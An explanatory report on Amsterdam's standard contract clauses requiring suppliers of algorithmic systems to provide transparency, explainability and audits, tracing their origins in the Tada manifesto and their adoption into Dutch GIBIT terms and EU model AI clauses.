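# Amsterdam's standard procurement clauses for algorithms and its digital-rights agenda

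## Why Amsterdam set terms for algorithms, and the Tada principles

Since 2017 the city of Amsterdam has tried to turn general principles about data and algorithms into duties for the companies that sell it software. The best-known result is a set of standard contract terms, the Amsterdam clauses, which require suppliers to tell the city how an algorithmic system works. The term "algorithmic system" covers any software that automatically makes predictions or decisions or gives advice using data analysis, statistics or self-learning logic. The clauses followed Tada, a manifesto of six values for a responsible digital city. Amsterdam also founded the Cities Coalition for Digital Rights with Barcelona and New York in 2018.

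### Software the city has to answer for

Software now helps city officials decide whom to fine, inspect or help. When a resident asks why, officials can answer only if they know how the software produced its result, and they may not know if a company built it.

In parking enforcement, a familiar example, camera cars drive past parked vehicles, and a vehicle without a matching payment gets a fine. De Kreek (2024) writes in *Re-design for professional leeway and community agency in existing urban technologies* that such systems leave officials less room for judgement and make decisions more black-and-white. One idea from the project's workshops was to teach the system to read a handwritten note saying the driver will be right back, and to return ten minutes later before issuing a fine.

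Amsterdam also uses self-learning software to sort residents' online reports about public space by type and forward them to a department. In its own account in the World Economic Forum's *Who writes the rules for a digital city?*, the city raises the concern that neighbourhoods that complain more may end up with cleaner streets than those where residents clean the streets themselves. A third use is image recognition, which finds building containers, scaffolding and portable toilets in street pictures. Containers matter because many of the city's old quay walls cannot bear their weight.

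Procurement law requires a Dutch city awarding a large contract to publish what it wants, state how it will judge the bids and treat bidders equally. Waag Futurelab (2024), an Amsterdam research institute for technology and society, divides the process into preparing the contract, running the tender and carrying out the work. The city can hardly change its requirements after publication, and has almost no room to do so after signature. If nobody asked for information about the algorithm at the start, the city will probably have to persuade the supplier to provide it later or pay for it. Standard contract terms help prevent this because a buyer drafts them once and attaches them to every tender of a certain kind. All bidders can then include them in their prices, and individual officials don't have to write their own.

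Suppliers have reasons to withhold information. Lavín Barrientos (2024) interviewed officials and outside experts for *Algorithmic Governance in Local Governments*, a master's thesis on Amsterdam, and found that vendors see disclosure as a threat to a product they hope to sell to many cities. A former digital-rights lead from Barcelona added that big technology firms often buy their data from third parties and struggle to account for it themselves.

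Dutch case law, however, favors disclosure. On 17 May 2017 the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, ruled on AERIUS, a government program that calculates how much nitrogen a farm or other project would deposit on protected nature areas. Permits depended on the result. The court held that the responsible ministers had to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the program in full, in good time and without being asked. Otherwise the decision would be a black box to the people it affects, who could not contest it on equal terms. The same reasoning applies to a city that uses software to issue fines or carry out inspections. But the duty falls on the public body, not the company that wrote the program, so a city that bought its software can meet the duty only if the supplier provides the necessary information.

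### Six values

Tada began as a manifesto, much looser than a contract. In 2017 the Amsterdam Economic Board, in which the region's companies, governments and knowledge institutions work together, convened meetings at which a mixed group of residents and professionals drew up six values. The name swaps the syllables of "data" and sounds like a conjuror's flourish. The Board's *Amsterdam aims to set an example in responsible data use* (2017) explains that Tada's makers wanted the pun to convey both optimism and caution. The campaign opened on 31 October 2017 with a panel debate, and the organisers asked signatories to take measures of their own and share them. The Board's *Manifesto Tada* counts more than a thousand people and organisations as signatories.

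The city set out the values at length in its data strategy for 2021–2022, Gemeente Amsterdam (2021), along with a list of actions. Read together, they give some idea of what each value meant in practice:

- "Inclusive" means that data may never exclude individuals or groups, and that steering by numbers may not harm people who depart from the norm. The city planned a team to search its datasets for groups that were under-represented and might get worse service as a result.
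- "Control" gives people a say over what others collect about them and do with it. Officials were to look into a "delete my data" button.
- "Human scale" means that data never have the last word and that officials deal with errors in a human way. An earlier wording, in Waag's *Tada data manifest*, included a right to be digitally forgotten.
- "Legitimate and monitored" gives residents and users a say in the design of the digital city. The 2021 text adds that data flows must be open to checking, and that the city uses data only in keeping with the context in which it gathered them.
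- "Open and transparent" commits the city to show what it does with which data. The nearest action was further work on the public register of algorithms, which the city had launched in September 2020.
- "From everyone, for everyone" treats data about the city as a common good, whoever collects them. New agreements with suppliers would therefore assign to the city the rights in any data collected or created under them.

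The last item comes closest to something a supplier has to sign. Several of the others were still promises to investigate.

In 2018 the new governing coalition of GroenLinks, D66, SP and PvdA made the Tada manifesto the foundation of its digital policy. Jan-Bert Vroege, a D66 councillor, praised it as a citizens' initiative, but Waag lists eight initiators, all of them organisations, including the city government.

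Lavín Barrientos reports that for the first years after adoption, a single official was responsible for putting the values into practice. The official ran workshops on ethical dilemmas with teams across the administration, trained colleagues to run more, and gathered an informal "coalition of the willing". Councillors helped by regularly asking about progress. A dedicated algorithm team came later, after the government demanded an assessment of the city's record on ethics and human rights in digital matters. The official used the findings to argue for resources, partly to avoid making empty ethical claims.

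### Can a value settle a purchase?

An obvious complaint about Tada is that it doesn't help a buyer choose between two products. *ThingsCon Salon on doing ethics September 6th 2023* (de Kreek, 2023) describes a game that illustrates this. Players took the parts of residents, building contractors, officials and others, and had to agree how often software looking for containers on weak quay walls should be allowed to raise a false alarm or miss a real container. Each group wanted different rates, and principles such as "inclusive" and "human scale" do not specify what the rates should be. The players also asked why the city did not simply approach the container companies about permits, which was a better question than what error rates to accept.

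*To what extent are Dutch citizens' interests and rights protected* criticises cities' ethical guidelines in general, and more harshly. This discourse analysis of guidelines representing at least five large Dutch cities found that they treat data as a promise for the future, assume that governments and companies will run digital public space together, and do not put citizens' interests at the centre. Tada's emphasis on control fits these findings poorly, but its sixth value fits them better, since the city's 2021 explanation of that value describes public-private partnerships as increasingly important.

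Tada's organisers acknowledged that ethical principles are abstract. The Amsterdam Economic Board's *Future plans for Tada* (January 2021) describes their response, a platform to bring together sellers of responsible technology and the officials who buy it. Willem Koeman of the board said that a responsible product may require new systems and retraining without being cheaper, faster or easier, and that the buyer's organisation has to pay for it. Aik van Eemeren of the city's technology office said that technology has no certification like the fair-trade and organic marks on milk cartons. The platform would display products that everyone involved agreed were in line with the Tada values, though Koeman and van Eemeren did not announce a Tada label. One such product was a crowd monitor at the Marineterrein site that blurs its images, counts people and deletes the footage.

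This concedes most of the objection. A showcase helps buyers who already want a responsible product find one, but it gives them nothing to hold the supplier to afterwards. Van Eemeren also saw that a platform open to anyone has no owner.

City officials found the values more workable as prompts for a procedure. The "ethical leaflet", nearly finished in September 2023, combines Tada with the steps of a moral deliberation. Like the leaflet in a box of medicine, it lists a technology's side effects and what the city will do about them. Officials work through seven steps, starting with why the city is doing the project at all. If the remedies are not good enough, they go back or drop the project. De Kreek was not sure whether residents took part.

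### The scan vehicle tender

In 2023 the city applied much the same idea to a purchase. It wanted a vehicle to photograph the streets so that software could find illegal objects. It knew that people feel spied on by such vehicles, more so when fines can follow, as openresearch.amsterdam's *Ethical data collection public space* acknowledges. So the city changed its approach. It would build the image-recognition models itself to keep control of the data, and it would require the supplier to join a design process with residents and researchers.

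*When 'doing ethics' meets public procurement of smart city technology* (2023) is a case study of how the requirements came about. Design researchers worked with the city and sorted the requirements into four layers: the physical vehicle and its presence in the street, the collection and processing of data, the procedures of the officials who act on the results, and democratic debate and decision-making. They turned a considerable number into requirements for the later design process, where participants could keep revising them, instead of specifications for the supplier. The researchers judged the approach a fruitful encounter between ethics and procurement. However, it makes those requirements harder to enforce, because a company can breach a specification much more easily than a promise to talk about privacy.

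The contract notice, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Ethische Beeldinwinning en Objectherkenning Openbare Ruimte* (2023), gives the proportions: an estimated forty rounds of fifty kilometres a year, and seventy hours a year of meetings. Three firms bid. The winner in December was Vélo Postal, a small or medium-sized Amsterdam company, with a contract worth €1.5 million. The Gemeente Amsterdam award notice shows what became of the values at the moment of choice:

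| Quality criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.30 |
| Innovation | 0.25 |
| Proof of concept | 0.20 |
| Representativeness, recognisability and communication with citizens | 0.15 |
| Service level agreement | 0.10 |

Price has a separate weight of 1, but the notice does not give the formula for combining it with quality, so it is unclear how much privacy counted against cost. The supplier must use the city's models to detect objects and anonymise the images, but the city can occasionally ask for a raw, unprocessed dataset.

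The city involved residents late. It published the tender in March 2023 and surveyed 862 members of its research panel that August, partly to recruit participants. About 66% were positive about scan cars, and a majority thought it important to make people and number plates unrecognisable. According to the City of Amsterdam (2024), the resident panel started on 9 February 2024, two months after the city had signed the contract. Waag Futurelab calls the tender an innovation partnership, a procedure in which buyer and company first develop a product together, but both official notices list it as a restricted procedure, in which shortlisted firms bid on terms already set.

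The vehicle was by now a bicycle, and the panel still had decisions to make about it. In sessions from April to June 2024, residents discussed four options for data, from extensive storage of images to location data alone. They also discussed using lights, stickers and QR codes to make it recognisable. In a street experiment in July, many passers-by did not fully understand what the bicycle was for.

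ECNL's *Amsterdam's journey in participatory AI development* (2025) credits the process with changes to data retention, to the vehicle's appearance and to when, where and how often it scans. ECNL, a non-profit organisation, is not neutral, because it was piloting its own engagement framework in the project, but it is open about the difficulties. Members of a focus group of about forty asked whether the vehicle should exist at all. The team let them discuss the question, and the project went ahead. Turning residents' concerns into technical specifications took constant dialogue, because engineers could otherwise substitute their own interpretation. The work added months to the schedule.

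Other projects seem to have done less to involve the people they affected. *Participatory Design Insights from AI Mobility Projects in Amsterdam*, which covers crowd-monitoring cameras, parking-scan vehicles and a routing project, found recurrent gaps in identifying and engaging them.

### What residents said, and where Tada stands now

A separate consultation asked residents about digital rights more broadly. *Discussing AI and Ethics with Local Communities* (Fontes and Jansen, 2025) describes this work, which the Technical University of Munich carried out with the city and its Digital Rights House. An online survey drew 331 complete responses. In September 2023, thirty people, mainly elderly residents and representatives of youth organisations, attended workshops where they built scenarios for air-quality monitoring, digital identity in public transport and video surveillance.

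The answers were more specific than any of Tada's values. Between 94 and 96% accepted air-quality sensors in public space, while respondents widely rejected facial recognition and AI surveillance in residential areas. Participants ruled out sensors in private or semi-private spaces, predictive systems for law enforcement and paying people to accept a technology. Knowing that a system was lawful did little to reassure them, and transparency, consent and trust in whoever held the data mattered more. A buyer could write several of these limits into a tender.

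The researchers acknowledge that the 331 responses were not representative of Amsterdam's population, and that taking part can appeal most to people who already have an interest or digital skills. There was also no set process for using the results in policy. Fontes and Jansen write that participation in the city's earlier efforts was often fragmented, came late and served mainly to consult or legitimise.

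Tada has become less prominent. The city's vision on AI, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Amsterdamse Visie op AI* (2024), follows three values in line with the Digital City Agenda for 2023–2026: people at the centre, reliable, and future-proof. When Fontes and Jansen set out Amsterdam's framework for algorithms in late 2025, they named that vision, a playbook on algorithms and a fairness handbook, but not Tada. The ethical leaflet retains some of the manifesto, and the scan-bicycle team was still discussing it in 2024. Newer documents seem to have displaced Tada's six values without anyone formally withdrawing them. "People at the centre" largely preserves "human scale", but none of the three new values clearly replaces the idea that data about the city belong to everyone.

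## What the Amsterdam clauses require of a supplier

Unlike Tada, the Amsterdam clauses bind a supplier once it signs a contract that contains them. They consist of nine short articles. According to the project, their main novelty is that they separate the information a city needs to account for an algorithmic system from the information a company may keep secret.

### Who wrote them, and when

NGI's *Public procurement conditions for trustworthy AI and algorithmic systems* dates the start of work on the clauses to late 2019, when the city brought together legal and procurement experts, suppliers and developers. Lavín Barrientos adds that the group included city lawyers and AI specialists from the consulting firm KPMG, and that the city established the terms in November 2020. The drafters discussed early versions with IT suppliers, who generally accepted that public tasks require transparency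 but worried about how far it would go and about their trade secrets.

Public Buyers Community's *Proposal for standard contractual clauses for the procurement of artificial intelligence* (2023), from a network of public purchasers hosted by the European Commission, gives an earlier date of 2018 for the city's development of the clauses. This is almost certainly wrong. Webinar slides from the European Commission (2021) name the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI as an inspiration for the clauses, and an EU expert group completed those guidelines only in April 2019. One of the city's own drafts, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Contractbepalingen in aanvulling op de AI voor het rechtvaardig gebruik*, supplements general purchasing terms registered on 27 May 2020. (The "AI" in its title is the Dutch abbreviation for those terms.) City of Amsterdam and City of Helsinki's undated *Memorandum of Understanding*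 still treats binding suppliers through contract terms as a goal, although both cities already belong to the Cities Coalition, founded in 2018. The evidence from these other documents fits a start in late 2019 and a finished text in November 2020.

### When the clauses apply

Article 1 of the full Dutch text, *Modelbepalingen voor gemeenten voor verantwoord gebruik van Algoritmische toepassingen*, covers any algorithmic system that a supplier provides and the city uses to make or prepare decisions, or in enforcement or fraud investigations. "Decisions" include practical measures as well as formal legal acts, if they significantly affect a resident, a visitor or a local business or institution, directly or indirectly. Decisions about the city's own employees also count.

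The clauses apply whether the supplier sells a product, provides a service or develops something to order. If the system comes in a package with other software, the whole package counts as the algorithmic system unless the parties agree otherwise. If a company adds a small scoring tool to a large case-management suite, the clauses could therefore cover the entire suite.

Suppliers may find this scope surprisingly broad. Van de Fliert, writing for the city in *Political Framework of Digital Rights for the public buyer*, advised other buyers to discuss the definition with suppliers, using examples. Van de Fliert also advised cities to hold the algorithms they build themselves to the same standard, since purchasing terms cannot cover those.

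### Data, quality and risk

Article 2 covers the data used to develop the system. The supplier must handle the data lawfully and follow a reasoned approach that aims to prevent errors, socially constructed distortion and unwanted bias as far as reasonably possible. If the city provided the data, the supplier must take the measures reasonably expected of it. For data from any other source, the supplier has a stricter duty to ensure that the handling meets these standards. A supplier selling a finished product guarantees that it has already done so. Because the duty concerns method, a supplier that followed a sound approach and still ended up with skewed data may have complied.

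Under article 3, the city holds all rights in the data it provides and in any data created or collected under the contract. The supplier may use the data only to carry out the contract, though the parties can agree on an exception for newly created data. On request, the supplier must destroy the data and prove it has done so, or hand them over in a common file format the city chooses. The city pays a reasonable fee for any conversion, and the supplier cannot suspend its other duties over a dispute about the fee. These rules make it easier to change suppliers.

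In Article 4, the supplier declares that the system was developed and works lawfully, that its development followed a reasoned approach, that it functions accurately and correctly, and that it suits its intended use. "Intended use" means solving the problem that the city defined before it started using the system, so the last declaration is only as precise as the city's description of that problem.

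Article 6 requires the supplier to use a current, recognised risk management strategy during development. Where relevant, the supplier must consider discrimination, data protection, the city's ability to keep control of the system, and the risk of failing to meet articles 2 and 4. It must document this work so that an auditor can check it.

If the supplier runs the system as a service or maintains it, article 7 extends these duties for the length of the contract. The system must continue to meet the four declarations, and the supplier must monitor the risks continuously, respond when its measures fail and tell the city about new risks without being asked. These continuing duties do not apply if the city buys the software outright and maintains it itself.

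### Three kinds of transparency

Article 5 divides information about the system into three kinds and sets different rules for each, because suppliers often regard source code as a trade secret and a resident who has been fined rarely needs to see it.

**Procedural transparency** covers the system's purpose, the choices and assumptions behind it, the categories of data used, how it provides for human intervention, the risks found and the measures against them, and who took part in development. The supplier must provide this information at the city's first request. The city may share it with anyone and publish it, and can require the supplier to complete an entry in a register of algorithms.

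**Technical transparency** can include source code, development data, technical specifications, the reasons for choosing a model and its parameters, and performance results. The city may ask for this information only when it needs it for an audit. It must keep confidential business information secret and destroy it afterwards, unless the law prevents this or the city needs the information in a dispute with the supplier or a third party. The supplier can choose to give the source code to an independent third party that the city appoints to carry out the audit. The supplier then pays the extra cost, and the city can demand an advance.

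**Explainability** concerns individual cases. The city must at all times be able to explain how the system works, and the supplier must cooperate fully and provide all the information needed. Unless the parties expressly agree otherwise, an explanation must identify the main factors behind the result and the changes in the input that would have produced a different one. It must also include any technical information a person needs to challenge the decision in an objection, an appeal or other legal proceedings. The city may share or publish all of this information.

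The three categories overlap, and article 5.6 lets the city choose whichever rule suits it best. For example, if a resident can't contest a decision without knowing how the model weighs two inputs, the city can demand that information under the explainability rule and then publish it, even though it is technical. NGI's account also allows for technical disclosure outside an audit when an explanation requires it. Trade secrets are therefore less protected than they would be under the audit rule alone.

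During the contract these are duties of result, so the supplier is in breach if it fails to provide the information, however hard it tried. It gets no extra payment for this work unless the parties agree otherwise. After the contract ends, these become duties of effort, so the supplier must make a proper attempt, and the city pays a reasonable fee. The continuing duties matter because a case about a fine can reach court after the city has moved to another supplier.

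### The audit

The city can audit whether the supplier is keeping to the contract, or have someone else do so, at most once per calendar year. Article 8 obliges the supplier to cooperate by providing procedural and technical transparency, explaining its risk management, making staff available for interviews and opening its premises. The city may publish the audit's conclusions, and this right takes precedence over the confidentiality rule in article 5.

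The audit ends with a report on how far the supplier has complied. If there are shortcomings, the city sets a reasonable deadline in the report for fixing them. A supplier that misses the deadline is automatically in default, and under Dutch law the city can then generally claim damages or terminate the contract without further warning.

Although the audit report covers every obligation in the contract, article 8.2 requires repair only when the supplier breaches "this article", meaning the audit article itself. Read literally, it sets a repair deadline for a company that locks out the auditors but not for one whose model is biased. In the city's draft tied to its 2020 purchasing terms, the repair duty applies to a breach of any of the clauses. The narrower wording looks like a drafting mistake, and a court might not apply it literally. Until a court rules that way, a buyer would be wise to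 correct the sentence or send a separate notice of default.

The city pays any auditor it hires. It also pays the supplier a reasonable fee for work on the audit, but the supplier must provide procedural and technical transparency at no charge. The supplier loses the fee if the audit shows it has broken the clauses on material points. Under Article 9, the city owes nothing extra for work under the clauses unless the clauses provide otherwise or the parties agree on a payment.

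### An invented case: the holiday let

Suppose a company sells Amsterdam a model that ranks addresses by the likelihood of illegal holiday letting. Inspectors visit an address near the top of the list, find tourists there and fine the resident. The resident objects and asks why the inspectors chose that home. Amsterdam did have an algorithm for this kind of enforcement, which the national Algorithm Register's *Municipality of Amsterdam* page now lists as out of use.

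The clauses apply because the city uses the model in enforcement. While the contract runs, the city can make these demands:

| Demand | Article | What the city may do with the answer | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main factors behind the address's rank, and what would have lowered it | 5.4 | Give it to the resident or a court, or publish it | Supplier |
| Data categories, assumptions, known risks and countermeasures | 5.1 | Share or publish it | Supplier |
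| Development data and performance results | 5.2 and 8.1 | Use it for the audit and keep business secrets confidential | Supplier |
| Source code | 5.2 and 5.3 | The same, or let an independent third party examine it | Supplier, including the extra cost of a third party |
| Interviews and site visits | 8.1 and 8.6 | Publish the audit's conclusions | City, unless the audit finds a material breach |

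The city would start with article 5.4. The supplier might answer that the address ranked high because of two complaints from neighbours and an earlier violation in the same building, and that it would have fallen below the inspection cut-off without the complaints. The city can give the resident this answer in full.

Suppose the resident then argues that the model singles out certain neighbourhoods. Under article 5.1, the city can ask how the supplier looked for discrimination, and publish the reply. If the reply is unconvincing, the city can order an audit, provided it hasn't already held one that year. Business secrets found in the audit normally remain confidential, but the city may keep and use the information it needs for the resident's case, because that case is a dispute with a third party.

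None of this necessarily cancels the fine. The model determined where the inspectors went, but they found the tourists themselves, and the city could argue that the fine rests on what the inspectors saw. The explanation would help the resident more if they objected to how the city selects people for inspection.

### Weak points in the design

The supplier has to provide most of the information only when the city asks for it. Under article 5.1, an official has to request procedural transparency, although NGI's account describes it as mandatory in every procurement. That official has to know that the clause exists and what to look for in the answer.

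The resident is not a party to the contract and cannot make the request. The resident's right to an explanation is a right against the city and comes from administrative law, including the AERIUS ruling. Choi, van Eck and Hukshorn (2021), in *Hoe gemeenten besluiten over algoritmen & mensenrechten*, found that the municipalities they studied had made no special arrangements for legal protection when using algorithms and relied on their ordinary objection and complaint procedures. They warned that staff who handle objections may work entirely apart from colleagues who understand the data. In such a city, an official could reject an objection without knowing that the supplier had to help explain the result.

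The clauses also set no minimum accuracy, measure of fairness or fixed penalty. According to the European Commission's webinar slides, standards were still under development, so the drafters concentrated on process and risk management. That is reasonable, since no single error rate would suit both parking cameras and benefit applications, and the terms have to cover both. A buyer can put figures in a tender's specifications, but without them "accurately and correctly" is hard to enforce. The lack of a fixed penalty also matters, because a city claiming damages normally has to show a loss, and when an official can't explain a fine, the harm falls mostly on the resident.

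Nouws, a researcher at TU Delft, thought the clauses could strengthen public bodies against outside developers but made a more basic criticism in *Toekomstverkenning consortium publieke controle op algoritmes* (2022), which is that they view the supplier's role too narrowly. They seem to assume that the supplier delivers only a technical product, although its design choices can affect how a policy works in practice. "Accurate and correct", for example, could mean few statistical errors or results that society finds acceptable. The clauses mostly allow the city to check these choices afterwards and do not address the fact that it has handed them to a company. Choi and colleagues describe the same problem on a larger scale. Many municipalities use the same software, so a company's interpretation of national rules affects all of them.

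This criticism seems right, though addressing it is a lot to expect of a standard contract. The city can make more of the choices itself by building the model, as it did for the scan vehicle, or by specifying those choices in the tender. Either option takes expertise that not every buyer has.

### A language model from a large provider

The clauses work best for a system like the one in the invented case, with a limited set of inputs and a supplier that built the model. They are harder to apply to ChatAmsterdam, a chatbot the city introduced for its own staff in November 2024. According to Algorithm Register's *ChatAmsterdam* (2025), it runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which Microsoft supplies through its Azure cloud service. The city has not changed the model or trained it on internal data.

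It is unclear whether the clauses apply to the chatbot. The city describes it as an internal tool that makes no independent decisions, and says its answers always go through an employee before any further use. But the clauses also cover the preparation of decisions. They probably apply when an official uses the chatbot to summarise a permit file before ruling on the application, and probably not when an official uses it to improve the style of a memo. Another tool Amsterdam lists in the register seems more clearly meant to help prepare decisions. It is a generative AI tool, still in development, that summarises earlier opinions on objections so that the city's lawyers can assess new ones faster.

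If the clauses do apply, article 3 fits well. The city was concerned that a supplier might use documents entered into a chatbot to train its model, and the article forbids that use of the city's data. The other articles are more difficult:

- Microsoft would have to guarantee how another company, OpenAI, collected and prepared its training data.
- It would have to declare that the model functions accurately and correctly, although the city itself warns that such models can answer from outdated or plainly wrong information.
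- In an audit, the city could ask for source code and training data that Microsoft may not be free to hand over.
- To explain an answer, someone would have to identify the main factors behind it and the changes to the prompt that would have altered it. Trying different prompts shows that the answer changes, but not reliably why.

For ChatAmsterdam, the city relies largely on controls it can operate itself. It stores all prompts and manually reviews them for bias, ethical risks and data leaks, and it has added its own filter to Microsoft's. The register entry lists a data protection assessment and the ethical leaflet but does not mention the Amsterdam clauses, so it is unclear whether Microsoft accepted them. Vereniging van Nederlandse Gemeenten's *Position paper AI algoritmen en gemeenten* (2026) lists purchasing terms in Amsterdam among municipal efforts to control generative AI, but does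 not establish whether a large provider would sign the Amsterdam clauses unchanged.

Municipal experts told Choi and colleagues that they could not feasibly negotiate with suppliers on their own. According to Lavín Barrientos, the coordinator of Amsterdam's algorithm work saw the clauses as a way to strengthen the city's bargaining position with large technology companies, but thought that effective negotiation often required coordination at national or even European level.

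### Evidence of use in Amsterdam

There appears to be no published account of an audit under article 8 or of a named supplier refusing the clauses. Copies of the Dutch text and the city's draft are on TenderNed, the Dutch government's tendering platform, which suggests that buyers have attached them to real tenders. The number of contracts that contain the clauses is unknown.

The most direct evidence comes from Lavín Barrientos. A former digital-rights lead for the city said that its procurement officers often overlooked the clauses because they did not see their relevance to purchases such as platforms for educational services. This is one person's account, but that person was well placed to know. Another obstacle is that the city signed some of its contracts before it had the clauses.

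The city's audit office examined Amsterdam's wider framework for controlling algorithms in 2023, along with three algorithms in use. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), the city executive's reply, reports that the framework gave sufficient attention to 49 of 61 relevant risks. The executive accepted all five recommendations, which included adopting a single definition of "algorithm", keeping a better overview of the algorithms in use and evaluating them periodically. The contract clauses are one of the framework's instruments, but the reply does not discuss them separately, and the figure of 49 measures the framework's coverage of risks rather than suppliers' compliance with their contracts.

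Existing confidentiality terms can still hinder transparency. Wray (2023), in *Standard launched to help cities open up about algorithms*, reports that cities at the forefront of algorithmic transparency named restrictive vendor confidentiality clauses among their difficulties. Article 5.1 addresses this in new contracts by giving the city the right to publish procedural information. However, the full Dutch text has no rule on which document prevails if the supplier's licence terms conflict with it. The city's draft gives the clauses precedence only over the city's own general purchasing terms. A buyer who also accepts a vendor's standard licence therefore has to state in the contract which document prevails.

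Without effective access to a supplier's software, a city can have trouble understanding and explaining its own decisions. Lavín Barrientos reports that an outside vendor controls the software in Amsterdam's scan cars and how it reaches decisions, which makes it difficult for the city to understand and explain the criteria behind its parking fines.

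## How the clauses passed into Dutch and EU model contracts

Amsterdam wrote its clauses for any municipality to use. Much of their wording later appeared in GIBIT, the standard IT purchasing terms of the Association of Netherlands Municipalities (VNG), and in the EU model clauses, a template for public bodies across the Union that buy AI. The versions differ mainly in how much a supplier may keep secret and in who decides whether a system's remaining risks are acceptable.

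### Bergen op Zoom's version

Bergen op Zoom, a town in the south-west of the Netherlands, took over the nine Amsterdam articles almost word for word and added a tenth. Gemeente Bergen op Zoom's *Contractbepalingen in aanvulling op de inkoopvoorwaarden voor verantwoord gebruik van Algoritmische toepassingen* (2025), dated 1 July 2025, contains four substantial additions:

- **AI Act questionnaire (article 5.1).** When the supplier fills in the town's form for the register of algorithms, it must also answer a short set of questions that gives a first estimate of the system's risk under the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI.
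- **Rights assessment (article 5.7).** If the town concludes from the answers that the system could harm fundamental rights, the supplier must cooperate in an assessment of its effects on human rights or of the ethics of its data use. It must then take whatever countermeasures the town considers advisable.
- **Notice of changes (article 7.4).** A supplier that runs or maintains the system must tell the town about new techniques, variables, data definitions or data sources, and about use in new contexts.
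- **Training (article 10).** The supplier must teach staff how the system works and what its risks and limits are, with materials in Dutch. The town pays for this at the contract rate or, if there is none, the supplier's normal market rate.

The town also corrected the drafting error in the audit article. The article's repair duty covers every obligation in the contract, and the town can check the repair.

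The rights assessment changes the balance of power most. Under the Amsterdam clauses, the supplier identifies the risks and chooses the measures against them. In Bergen op Zoom, the town can also order measures, and it owes nothing extra for them unless the parties agree otherwise. Bidders therefore have to price work that nobody has yet specified, and a cautious company might add a large margin or not bid. Because the procedure starts with the supplier's own answers, a supplier that plays down the risks can avoid the assessment if officials don't check those answers.

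Amsterdam also adapted the text. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Contractbepalingen in aanvulling op de GIBIT*, an undated draft on TenderNed, makes the clauses a supplement to GIBIT and gives them priority if the two conflict. The draft defines GIBIT as the terms Amsterdam registered in September 2017, so Amsterdam was probably the buyer. It is unclear which buyer posted the unaltered model text on TenderNed.

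### GIBIT

The Amsterdam clauses apply only if a municipality decides to attach them, and Amsterdam's own procurement officers often overlooked them. Officers are less likely to overlook the GIBIT purchasing conditions. In December 2023 VNG adopted an edition of GIBIT with a new article 13 on algorithmic systems. Municipalities must use that edition unless they can explain why they don't, according to Gemeente Zwolle's *GIBIT 2023 inkoopvoorwaarden voor ICT diensten- en producten* (2024), a proposal to the city's executive with notes on each changed article.

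VNG Realisatie, VNG's implementation arm, adopted the current edition, *GIBIT 2025* (2026), on 12 February 2026. Its definition of an algorithmic system repeats Amsterdam's and adds that AI systems are included. Under article 13, the supplier guarantees a structured approach to preventing "socially constructed distortion", inaccuracies, errors, mistakes and unwanted bias as far as reasonably possible. The Amsterdam clauses have the same list in the same order. The notes in Zwolle's proposal trace several other new provisions to central government's IT terms but give no source for article 13. Its Amsterdam origin is therefore an inference, though it is hard to see how two drafters would have written the same list independently.

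GIBIT is stricter than the Amsterdam clauses in some respects. Its Article 13 applies to every algorithmic system a municipality buys under these terms, whether or not officials use it for decisions or enforcement. The supplier must also "guarantee" accuracy, whereas the Amsterdam clauses require it to "declare" this. Under GIBIT a guarantee is a duty of result, and a supplier that blames a defect on someone else has to prove it.

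It is more lenient about data than the Amsterdam clauses, which forbid a supplier from using data the city provides to improve its product and processes. It allows such use provided that nobody can trace the improvement back to the municipality and any use of personal data follows the data processing agreement. According to the notes on the 2023 edition, the drafters accepted that an algorithm needs input to improve, but wanted the data fully anonymised first.

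GIBIT also protects trade secrets more than the Amsterdam clauses do. The supplier must explain an individual result in enough detail for a court to review it, at no extra charge, but the municipality may not pass on any trade secrets in the explanation. These rules can conflict, for example when a resident can contest a fine only by knowing how heavily a model weighs neighbours' complaints, and the supplier regards that weight as a trade secret. Under the Amsterdam clauses, the city could demand the figure as part of the explanation and publish it. Under GIBIT, it would first have to argue that the figure isn't a trade secret, or find another legal ground for disclosing it to the court.

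The 2023 edition also made audits harder to start. A municipality has to tell the supplier what prompted the audit and first ask for any general report by an outside auditor, neither of which the Amsterdam clauses require. VNG also cut the supplier's maximum liability from ten times the annual fee per incident to twice the fee, and the 2025 edition keeps that limit for most kinds of damage. Twice the annual fee may be very little for a cheap scoring tool that affects thousands of residents.

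Article 14, new in the 2025 edition, covers AI systems specifically. The supplier must help the municipality classify the system under the AI Act and warn it at the bidding stage if the system will very probably count as high-risk. If the system is high-risk, the supplier guarantees a conformity assessment, the CE mark and a quality management system. The supplier must also try to keep the municipality from becoming the system's "provider" under the Act, a role with much heavier duties than that of a user. This could mean warning officials not to modify the system in certain ways.

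The article's rules on extra safety measures are very different from Bergen op Zoom's. If a municipality asks for measures that the supplier could not have foreseen when it made its offer, and the supplier is the provider under the AI Act, the supplier has twenty working days to propose a scope, a schedule and a price. The measures become binding only once the municipality agrees, and the municipality pays for the testing. This is fairer to bidders, but a small municipality may be unable to afford the safeguards it wants.

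Municipalities can combine GIBIT with the Amsterdam clauses. Annexes to a contract take priority over GIBIT's terms, so a buyer that attaches the Amsterdam clauses can keep their stricter rules. Licence terms for third-party software rank higher still if the supplier disclosed them in its offer, which could matter for a product built on another company's language model.

### The EU model clauses

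Amsterdam began promoting its approach abroad in 2020, in a position paper with Helsinki, the British innovation foundation Nesta, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute in New York. The European Commission held a webinar on the clauses in June 2021. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, borrowed a little from them in its requirements for smart-city platforms.

Unlike GIBIT, the EU text has a documented link to Amsterdam. Jeroen Naves of the Dutch law firm Pels Rijcken, who had worked on the Amsterdam clauses, drafted it. The Public Buyers Community issued versions in April and September 2023, and both name the Amsterdam clauses as their basis. Living-in.EU's *Standard EU model contractual AI clauses* reports that legal experts and public buyers discussed the text at two round tables between the two versions. According to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins, translations into all EU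 languages had followed by October.

The EU adopted the AI Act on 13 June 2024, and the Public Buyers Community then revised the clauses to match it. Its *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* contains a version for high-risk AI systems, a light version for other systems, and a commentary. The texts are dated February 2025 and came out on 5 March. The OECD added an entry on the light version to its policy database in May 2026 that still describes the February 2025 text, so there had probably been no newer version by then.

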